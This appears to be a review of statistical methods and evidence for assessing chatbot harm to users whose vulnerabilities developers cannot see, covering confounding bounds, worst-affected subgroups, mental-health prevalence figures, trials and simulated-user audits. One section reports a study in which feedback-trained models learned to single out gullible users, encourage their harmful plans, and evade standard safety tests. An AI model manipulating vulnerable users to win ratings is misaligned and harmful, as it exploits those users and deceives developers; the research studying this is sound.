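$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda .$$

If $\Lambda=1$, the trait did not affect who received which action. If $\Lambda=2$, it could at most double or halve the odds of receiving a given action. The model also assumes that $x$ and $u$ together account for all the confounding.

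People who received an action also have to stand in for those who did not, and $\Lambda$ limits how different the two groups can be. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, give a formula for the lowest average outcome of action $a$ that is consistent with the data:

$$\mu^-_\Lambda(x,a)=E\left[Y\,\mathbb{1}\{A=a\}\left(1+\frac{1-e_a(x)}{e_a(x)}\,\Lambda^{-\operatorname{sgn}(Y-q)}\right)\Big|\,X=x\right].$$

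Here $e_a(x)$ is the share of people with $x$ who received action $a$, and $q$ is the quantile of their outcomes at level $1/(1+\Lambda)$. The 1 in the brackets counts each recipient once. The rest of the weight represents people who did not receive the action. It is $\Lambda$ times larger than usual for outcomes below $q$ and $\Lambda$ times smaller for outcomes above it. Reversing the sign of the exponent and taking the quantile at $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$ gives the highest possible average, $\mu^+_\Lambda$.

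For example, in the half of the running table with $X>0.5$, suppose again that past decision-makers gave action $-1$ to nine in ten people with $S=0$ and to one in ten with $S=1$. The odds of receiving action $-1$ are 9 for the first group, 1/9 for the second, and 1 overall, so the correct $\Lambda$ is 9. The true averages are 16 for action $-1$ and 14 for action 1.

| $\Lambda$ | Possible average, action $-1$ | Possible average, action 1 |
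|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 to 9.4 | 13.1 to 13.4 |
| 9 | 6.2 to 16.0 | 13.1 to 14.0 |

Jin and colleagues consider two criteria. The first chooses the action with the higher lowest possible average, which is action 1 at every $\Lambda$ in the table. The second keeps a baseline action unless the alternative's lowest possible average exceeds the baseline's highest. With action $-1$ as the baseline, it switches to action 1 only when $\Lambda$ is below about 6.4. With action 1 as the baseline, it never switches. At $\Lambda=9$, the second criterion therefore keeps whichever action is the baseline, which is reasonable if the baseline is a well-tested standard of care but arbitrary if it is only what the chatbot did last month.

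Kallus and Zhou also measure improvement over a baseline, but their bound is looser than that of Jin and colleagues. They reweight the recipients of an action and require the weights to be correct only on average over all recipients. The true weights must also be correct on average at each $x$, so their bound allows for scenarios that could not have produced the data, and the resulting rules keep the baseline too often. The formula of Jin and colleagues enforces the requirement at each $x$ exactly. Their estimates also tolerate larger errors in the underlying models, so an analyst can fit those models with flexible machine learning and then find the best rule with standard software.

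Recommendations can change a lot with $\Lambda$. On data from a US job-training study, the ordinary method recommends training nearly everyone. As $\Lambda$ rises, the robust method narrows this to people with more education but low earlier earnings. On data from Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, the ordinary method recommends enrolling no children, whereas the robust one favours those with lower family incomes and less-educated mothers. Nobody has tested these rules in a trial, so these applications don't show that the robust rules work better.

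$\Lambda$ cannot be estimated from the data. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change, on the assumption that the hidden confounder has about as much influence as the recorded variables. This can make $\Lambda$ much too small when the hidden variable is the one that mattered most to advisers. If no recorded variable shifts the odds by more than a factor of 3, an analyst of the table above would wrongly conclude that action 1 has the higher average.

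Developers may need the model less than doctors do. A chatbot sees only the conversation and the user's profile. If the developer has stored all of that, an illness could have affected the reply only through what is in the stored record, so $\Lambda$ is 1. Confounding returns if the analyst replaces the conversation with a short summary, or if users regenerate answers until they get one they like.

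Even with the right $\Lambda$, the method protects only against errors in estimating the average. For $X\le 0.5$, suppose again that advisers gave the direct answer to nine in ten healthy users and one in ten ill ones. At $\Lambda=9$, the direct answer averages at least 15 and the cautious one at most 12.9. Both criteria therefore choose the direct answer, which does have the higher average, even though ill users get 0 from it.

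### The worst-affected fraction

An analyst who does not know which attribute matters can search for the people a change affects worst. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average effect, among people with $X=x$, of switching from one action to another. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the people studied and find the one with the worst average effect. If higher outcomes are better, this equals

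$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\tau(X)),$$

the average of $\tau(X)$ over the fraction $\alpha$ of people for whom it is lowest. The analyst does not have to list groups in advance, which is useful when an effect depends on a combination of age, income and education that nobody thought to check. Jeong and Namkoong suggest computing the value for many levels of $\alpha$ and noting where its sign changes.

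The average effect can change sign even when the worst-affected group includes most of the population. In the paper's example, a treatment meant to lower some quantity lowers it by 0.1 on average, and the effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Among the worst-affected 90% of people ($\alpha = 0.9$), the treatment raises the quantity on average. (The paper gives the increase as 0.184, but its formula yields about 0.095.) Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ protects smaller groups but requires larger samples.

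Training can use the same idea. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, considers populations within a set distance of the one that produced the data, and looks for the rule with the best average effect in the least favourable of them. In a partly simulated test based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, such rules did better than ordinary ones when the training and test counties differed.

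These populations differ only in how common each value of $X$ is. If a rule may assign any action at any $X$, the mean-optimal rule, which picks the action with the better average effect at each $X$, is best in all of them. Robustness to changes in the distribution of $X$ therefore alters a decision only when the rule is restricted, for example by a limit on its complexity. It never makes the chatbot treat users with the same $X$ more cautiously.

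The same limitation affects the search for the worst-affected people. For $X\le 0.5$, switching from the cautious to the direct answer raises the outcome of healthy users by 19 points and lowers that of ill users by 13. If the groups are equal in size, $\tau(X)$ averages these effects to 3 for everybody. By this measure, the worst-affected quarter gains 3 points, but it could consist entirely of ill users, who lose 13.

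Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves that the error always has this direction. If $\delta$ is the effect on an individual, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\delta)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\tau(X)).$$

The right-hand side covers only subpopulations that $X$ can describe, while the left-hand side covers all subpopulations. A negative value on the right therefore proves that the change hurts a sizeable group, but a positive value does not rule this out. In a study of French job-search counselling, Kallus found that a hypothetical change with a small average benefit would hurt a substantial part of the population.

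A bound in the other direction requires a limit on how much effects vary among people with the same $X$. The spread of outcomes provides one, because the standard deviation of $\delta$ cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the outcomes under the two actions. In the example, those are 15 and 1, so the worst-affected half loses at most $16-3=13$ points on average, which in this case equals the true loss.

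Comparing the whole distributions of outcomes is even more informative. Half the users would score 0 with the direct answer, and nobody would score below 11 with the cautious one. A randomised test would therefore show that half the users score at least 11 points lower with the direct answer, even though its average is higher. The test would not identify these users as the ill ones.

Developers may prefer to ask how many people lose a given amount. Lambros and Melo (2026), in *Welfare at Risk*, adapt the inequality by fixing a loss, such as 10 points, and finding the largest share of people whose average loss is at least that much. The share computed from $\tau(X)$ is a lower bound on the share computed from individual effects. In the example, the lower bound is 0 and the true share is 55%. The true share exceeds the 50% who each lose 10 points or more because the ill users lose 13 points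 on average, so the group can include a few people who gain and still average a 10-point loss.

### How many people does a change harm?

Suppose a developer randomly assigns millions of users to an old or a new chatbot and records only whether each user's health deteriorates. The rates are 5% under the old chatbot and 4% under the new one. This result is consistent with the new chatbot preventing deterioration in one user in a hundred and causing it in none. It is also consistent with the new chatbot preventing deterioration in five users in a hundred and causing it in four others who would have been fine with the old one.

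| Share of all users who would deteriorate | If the change harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the new chatbot | 0% | 4% |
| Only with the old chatbot | 1% | 5% |
| With either | 4% | 0% |
| With neither | 95% | 91% |

Both columns produce rates of 5% and 4%. Among a million users, the change might harm anywhere from 0 to 40,000. No user tries both chatbots from the same starting point, so even a perfect randomised test of any size cannot narrow this range.

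Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest possible range. If $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ are the rates of deterioration under the old and new versions among people with $X=x$, the share harmed lies between

$$E\big[\max\{r_1(X)-r_0(X),\,0\}\big]\quad\text{and}\quad E\big[\min\{r_1(X),\,1-r_0(X)\}\big].$$

Additional visible information can narrow the range of possible harm. Say a tenth of users ask about dieting, and their rate rises from 14% to 22%, while everyone else's falls from 4% to 2%. The overall rate still falls from 5% to 4%, but now we know the change must harm at least $0.1\times 8\%=0.8\%$ of users.

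The upper limit is still 4%. It falls only if, for some value of $X$, the two rates add up to more than 100%. For a rare harm, that requires finding users who are very likely to deteriorate whichever chatbot they use. Splitting users into finer groups can therefore prove that a change does harm, but it rarely proves that the harm is small.

Such a test also cannot prove that a rule causes harm if the rule already picks the better chatbot for each $X$. Kallus shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome, it is always possible that such a rule harms nobody compared with making the opposite choices. In the example, the developer would keep the old chatbot for questions about dieting and use the new one for everything else. Up to 3.2% of users might still be worse off than under the opposite arrangement, but the data could not reveal this. A graded outcome can reveal hidden harm, as it did in the comparison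 of the direct and cautious answers, so a developer who wants to detect such harm should record how badly users fared as well as whether they got worse.

The share of users harmed also includes users harmed by chance. If an ill user and a healthy user each have a 4% chance of a bad reaction to the new chatbot, they contribute equally to that share. A developer who knew the exact share would still not know whether ill users bear more of the harm.

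### Better measurement or a larger sample

Since more logs do not remove these ranges, a developer has to consider paying for information about $S$. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, compares rules that ignore a hidden trait with rules that use a noisy measurement of it. Leaving out constants, the largest average shortfalls from a rule that knows the trait are of the order of

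$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}+\sigma_0 \quad\text{without the measurement, and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{v'}{n}}+\rho \quad\text{with it.}$$

Here $n$ is the sample size, and $v$ and $v'$ measure how complex the rules are. $\sigma_0$ reflects how much the trait changes the treatment's effect among people with the same $X$, and $\rho$ is the typical error of the measurement. Only the square-root terms shrink as the sample grows. A measurement is worth having if it removes more error through $\sigma_0$ than it adds through $\rho$ and the extra complexity.

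Opocher applies this to a trial in India that gave grants of about \$100 to small-business owners. The hidden trait was business skill, which the original researchers measured by having five peers rank each owner. Using the rankings to choose recipients raised average welfare by 3% over a rule based on ordinary characteristics. Ignoring skill was never the best choice at any budget. With a small budget, it was better to pay for two rankers per owner and include more owners, and with a large one, to use as many rankers as possible.

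These rules use the measurement to assign grants, which a rule for a hidden attribute cannot do, and they are designed to achieve a high average. Measurement error can harm a worst-case rule even more. Suppose 1% of users with $X\le 0.5$ are ill, and the developer gives a sample of users a questionnaire that detects 90% of the ill but also flags 5% of the healthy. Only 15% of the flagged users are ill, and the flagged users' average outcome is 25.4 with the direct answer and 11.3 with the cautious one. A rule trained on these labels therefore wrongly gives everyone the direct answer, and would do so even if the sample were a hundred times larger.

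If the developer repeats the questionnaire and counts only users flagged both times, 77% of them are ill. Their average with the direct answer falls to 7.0, and the infimum-optimal rule now selects the cautious answer, as it would with perfect records. Giving the questionnaire once to more users, however many, would not have changed the decision.

Once the labels are accurate, sample size matters again, specifically the number of ill users. If outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of 10, estimating the effect on ill users to within 3 points takes about 170 of them, split evenly between the two answers. If 1% of users are ill, the developer must check about 17,000 users to find 170 who are. Checking only users who write in forum jargon would take little more than 200 checks, but the result would apply only to ill people who write that way.

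Repeating a measurement works only if the errors are independent. Opocher distinguishes random error, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, from constant bias, which does not. Someone who hides an eating disorder on the first questionnaire will probably hide it on the second, so finding these users requires another source of information, such as medical records that they agree to share.

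## Do harms from chatbots depend on user attributes that developers cannot see?

A worst-case rule and an ordinary average can disagree only if a reply helps one hidden group and hurts another, and the two groups look alike in the visible information $X$. The running example assumes both. There is good evidence that real chatbots have many vulnerable users, but much less evidence that the same reply affects them and other users in opposite ways.

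### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) appears to contain the most recent company estimates, which are given as shares of users. The company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and multiplying the shares by this figure gives an estimated number of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 1.2 billion | Share of messages |
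|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

The conversion assumes the shares have not changed since October 2025. Some users show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.8 and 4.4 million people a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives the 0.15% figure for attachment, but takes it from OpenAI, so it is not an independent estimate.

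Rare conditions are hard to count because even an accurate detector, like the eating-disorder questionnaire described earlier, can flag more healthy people than ill ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small changes in method can change the estimates a lot.

The figures also count only people whose conversations showed signs of their condition. The table omits a user with an eating disorder who asks for a diet plan in ordinary words, and a user with suicidal thoughts who only asks for help with a spreadsheet. The number of users whose condition remains hidden could be much larger, and developers cannot determine it from chat logs.

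Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It rated how vulnerable the user seemed and whether the conversation could leave them with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that were not really their own. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any of these harms became more common as vulnerability increased.

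This pattern could arise because vulnerable users are easier to harm, but there are other explanations. The same model judged vulnerability and potential harm from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could score high on both. People in a crisis may also talk more about relationships, and about 8% of all conversations on that topic had potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The ratings also mostly measure potential harm rather than harm that occurred. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because users may never return to report it.

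### Trials that measured people beforehand

A randomised trial can test whether a chatbot's effect depends on a user trait. Researchers measure the trait, randomly assign people to different chatbots, and check whether the difference in outcomes between chatbots is larger, smaller or reversed among people who have more of the trait.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment that assigned 981 people to nine versions of a daily ChatGPT conversation. Each version paired a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Some effects depended on how people started out. Among people who were initially highly emotionally dependent on the chatbot, those who got the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those who got text. Non-personal topics, such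 as how historical events shaped technology, led to more compulsive or excessive use among people who were already prone to it.

For someone one standard deviation above average at the start, each of these differences is about 0.1 points on a questionnaire scale that runs from 1 to 4 or 5. If non-personal topics made little difference to compulsive use on average, the second result would mean that they reduced it for some people and increased it for others, which would make a worst-case rule relevant.

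However, Fang and colleagues took their initial measurements of dependence and compulsive use after people had already used the chatbot for a week. By then the assigned version could have influenced the scores, so they are not reliable measures of traits that people had before the trial. Loneliness and socialising do not have this problem, but the evidence that they change the chatbot's effects is weaker. Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already saw few others, with a p-value of 0.02. With four outcomes and four comparisons for each, about one of the sixteen results would reach the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The reported coefficient is also negative, which would ordinarily mean that the reduction was larger among people who socialised more at the start.

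People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others also ended the trial lonelier than their initial loneliness would predict. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the same might have happened without one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. The versions that sought a relationship made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the versions that avoided a relationship.

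Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed. They treat growing distress at parting from the AI, combined with declining liking for it, as a sign of dependency. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. The reported odds imply that about a fifth of the people who talked to a relationship-avoiding version also showed the pattern, so much of it may be ordinary fluctuation. The classification depends on how people responded, so it does not identify a trait that a developer could have looked for in advance.

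An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a small group. The 95% interval for emotional health in this trial runs from $-0.05$ to $0.05$ standard deviations. If one participant in twenty had lost a full standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average effect would be $-0.05$, still inside the interval. The groups in OpenAI's table are far smaller than one in twenty. If the 2,028 participants had resembled ChatGPT's users, about three would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week and one or two signs of psychosis, so no trial of this size can estimate a chatbot's effect on them.

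In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person, although most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, against 86% of the two-week group, which could distort the comparison. Weighting the results to account for dropouts gave similar estimates.

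The effect did not depend on how long people used AI each day, but it was stronger for those with older accounts. If account age is also in standard-deviation units, an account one standard deviation newer than average was associated with no effect, and an account one standard deviation older with a reduction of about 0.2. Developers can see account age, so it belongs in $X$. The benefit also shrinks for newer users without clearly turning into a harm, so this variation would not make a worst-case rule give a different result from an average.

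*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. But the trial did not randomise how human the companion seemed, so seeing it as more human may not have caused the larger reported effects.

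### Worse answers for some dialects

A chatbot can also give different groups different replies. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, equivalent questions in several English dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects, and typing errors widened the gap.

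Earlier studies tested the underlying language models. In one that Harvey and colleagues review, models associated the writers of tweets in African American English with lower-prestige jobs and more criminality than the writers of matched tweets in standard American English. In another, native speakers of several dialects found replies to minoritised dialects more stereotyping and condescending. Harvey and colleagues criticise the matched tweets because the workers who "translated" them into standard American English also made them more formal and often removed swear words. Some of the difference may therefore be due to swearing rather than dialect. Harvey and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the same question in each dialect.

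A user's messages show which dialect they speak, so a chatbot responds to the user's background even though the developer may have no record of it. In the notation of the earlier sections, $X$ contains information about $S$. If dialect speakers get less accurate answers, fixing this doesn't require a worst-case rule, because giving them correct answers doesn't harm other users. The developer only has to notice the gap in accuracy, which an average over all users can hide.

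Dialect, race and sex may also be the wrong categories for comparing users. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that the same reply can hurt one member of a demographic group and not another, because they interpret it in light of different experiences. The paper illustrates this with an invented exchange and offers no measurements. If the argument is right, an analyst who records only the usual demographic labels will average harmed and unharmed users together.

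### A model that learned whom to manipulate

The clearest demonstration that a chatbot can single out vulnerable people comes from a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to earn thumbs-up ratings. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, and the language models playing those users rated its replies. The best- and worst-rated conversations then became training data for the next round.

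In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement, while the others gave higher ratings to sound advice. Each user's short background suggested either that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions.

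Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from the background and encourage their harmful plans. It behaved normally with everyone else.

A hypothetical set of ratings shows why such a small group is enough. Each entry is one group's average rating of one reply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ordinary users (98%) | Exploitable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.8 | 0.3 |
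| Encouragement | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A model that cannot tell the groups apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, for an average of 0.790. Distinguishing them raises the average to 0.802, because the model can then give encouragement to exploitable users alone. The other 98% get the same replies as before, so nothing offsets this small gain. Training that keeps pushing the average up will eventually produce this behavior, and the developer will see a slightly more popular chatbot.

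The average hides the harm here because the people who are harmed give higher ratings, so the harm counts in favour of the reply. In the running example, ill users' bad outcomes counted against the direct answer, but other users' outcomes outweighed them. A worst-case rule that used the same ratings would not help. The lowest-scoring group averages 0.3 when everyone gets sound advice and 0.8 under targeted encouragement, where it is the ordinary users. Maximising the worst group's rating would therefore favour the manipulative model even more strongly than maximising the average would. The outcome $Y$ has to measure what happens to people rather than how they rate the reply.

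The attribute was hidden only from a developer who looked at average ratings. The cue was in the model's input, so $S$ had again leaked into $X$. An audit that asked the same questions without the users' backgrounds could have missed the behaviour entirely, which is one reason to give simulated users detailed circumstances. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reliably reveal it either, since the manipulative models often scored no worse on them than the original. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, scores on safety tests improved but the harmful behaviour fell only a little. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes taught the model subtler forms of manipulation.

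The experiment used a small model and simulated users, and another language model wrote the backgrounds specifically to imply gullibility. Real cues may be fainter, and real users who welcome harmful encouragement may have less in common. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it did not measure how often deployed chatbots do it.

Later work with real people supports part of the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations rated by Claude users, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. They also found that a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more of this potential, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. In the trial by Kirk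 and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would overestimate how much people like such a chatbot.

None of these results shows a deployed model learning to target a minority. In the rated conversations, users may have sought agreement and rated it highly without training playing any role. The share of conversations with this potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether the change was in the models, the users, or only in which users chose to leave ratings.

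Developers can use the same leaked information to protect people. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and the company now trains ChatGPT to take those signs into account. In OpenAI's internal tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, this training improved the rate of safe replies by 50%. This is some evidence that identical messages can call for different replies, at least when the user has given a clue earlier in the conversation.

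### Benefits, reverse causation and lawsuits

Vulnerable users may also be the ones who gain most from a chatbot. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of surveyed people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. These figures don't show that the chatbots' advice helped, but a chatbot that refused such conversations out of caution would deprive millions of young people of a source of advice they use, and some of them may have no other.

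*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on companion chatbots such as Replika and describes users who say the chatbot gives them friendship and emotional support. One study identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but also scored higher on problematic use. Whether the chatbot is good or bad for them depends on whether the outcome is loneliness or problematic use. A worst-case rule that scored only dependence would treat as harmful something they may have good reason to want.

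If a lonely person tells a chatbot about a bad week and gets only a helpline number, the cautious reply could be the harmful one. The least favourable hidden case would then be a user with nobody else to talk to, and a worst-case rule might recommend more engagement. The running example instead assumes that caution is the safer reply for the ill user.

Surveys of existing users cannot settle whether chatbots cause harm, because people who are already lonely may turn to them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and followed them up later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and these users also spent less time with other people. Following people over time helps, but someone who is losing friends might both keep using a companion and feel worse because of the lost friendships. The main analysis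 also counts people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use. If people tend to stop when their lives improve, this would make companionship look harmful, though the results were consistent among the 331 who carried on.

The trials give some reason to distrust correlations with heavy use in particular. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much time to spend. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away from randomly chosen people, loneliness did not fall more among heavy users than among light users, as it should have if daily hours were causing it.

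News reports describe harms too rare for any of these trials to detect. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* collects users' accounts of delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A worst-case rule is meant for users who do not disclose such an attribute to the chatbot, so it is little help to someone who already has.

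Such cases can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but not how often. If 1.8 million people show signs of suicidal planning in a week, some ChatGPT users will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and their conversations will look terrible afterwards. News reports also rarely cover people who decided against suicide after a conversation.

Lawsuits are a selected sample in the same way, since only people who have suffered harm, or their families, have a reason to sue. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined multiple mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that lawyers intend to file more. The company adds that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but a complaint is one side's account, and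 even many complaints do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

Litigation could still produce data that developers' logs lack. If a court obtains both a user's conversations and their medical records, it has $X$, $S$, $A$ and $Y$ for the same person. But everyone in these cases had a bad outcome. To estimate whether a reply harms people with a given illness, an analyst would also need data on users with that illness who got the same reply and were fine, and on others who got a different reply. Lawsuits would not supply this data, because those users do not sue.

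## How can an auditor measure harm to users it cannot identify?

From ordinary logs, an auditor can calculate only a range for a hidden group's outcomes, but the auditor can create the missing data. The auditor can have a language model play users with chosen attributes, or recruit real users who agree to have their attributes measured. Simulated users cost little and cannot be hurt, but measuring how replies affect health requires real users.

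### Simulated users with known vulnerabilities

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a method that uses three language models in each conversation. One plays the user, one is the chatbot being tested, and one scores the chatbot's replies. The simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. It also has one of six intents, such as getting permission for a risky step or making the chatbot its main emotional support.

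This gives 30 profiles. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each one three times against each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The judge gave scores from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk, including reinforcement of false beliefs and mishandling of self-harm. Most of the results use one of these dimensions, a general score for "concerning behaviour".

That score was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. It was also high when users glorified their condition, sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky, and low when they wanted reassurance. Replies to users with OCD were mostly safe, but were more concerning when those users sought dependence or planned a risky action. Simulated healthy adults with the same six intents served as controls, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less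 concerning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. The other six models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, and another Claude model judged the conversations. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's audit with GPT-5 as both user and judge, the chatbot's average score rose to 1.9. They report that this is still the lowest score, but they compare it with the other chatbots' scores from the original audit. A second check supports the ranking more strongly. GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations, and its scores largely agreed with the original judge's (a correlation of 0.91).

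Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly in those involving mania and psychosis. To see whether one bad reply leads to others, Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges.

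Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at $r = 0.49$, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge's scores therefore matched a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor's did, but the doctors did not agree much with each other. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the doctors have in common would correlate with each of them at only $\sqrt{0.41} = 0.64$. Only ten of the 27 gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely.

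Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a "risk floor" for real conversations. That interpretation seems too strong, because each simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure, and few real users try to. The results show which failures are possible and where they are easiest to provoke, but not how often they happen.

The audit also tests how chatbots respond to attributes that users reveal, rather than hidden ones. The simulated users were instructed to express their symptoms, so a depressed user sounds hopeless and a user with psychosis describes being watched. $X$ therefore contains strong evidence of $S$, and a chatbot that scores badly has failed to respond to visible signs. The user with an eating disorder who asks an ordinary question about dieting gives no such signs.

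### Telling the judge what the chatbot does not know

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) come closer to that case. They kept the question and the reply fixed and changed only what the judge knew about the user. The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled *Safer for Whom?*, the eating-disorder study by Wang and colleagues.

Researchers used Reddit posts to write questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 facts such as income, debts and illnesses. OpenAI's o3 model then rated every reply twice, once without the user's profile and once with it, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

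| User's vulnerability | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile, health | Judge with the profile, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | about 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

For all three chatbots, a judge that didn't see the user's profile rated advice to highly vulnerable users "safe", while a judge that saw the profile rated the same advice "somewhat unsafe". Each rating made with a profile is an estimate of how safe a given reply to a given question is for a user with a given hidden attribute. A worst-case rule needs such estimates.

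In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added the top one, three or five facts from the user's profile to the question and collected new replies. They ranked the facts either by how relevant professionals considered them to safety or by how likely people said they were to mention them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, partly because the two lists were nearly the same. On health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. With five facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still a point below the context-blind score.

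Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. A model that has read about a user's debts, illness and isolation may give any reply a lower score, even a good one. An auditor could test for this by giving the judge profiles with serious hardships that are irrelevant to the question. If the scores fall as much as they did with the original profiles, the judge is reacting to the hardship rather than the advice.

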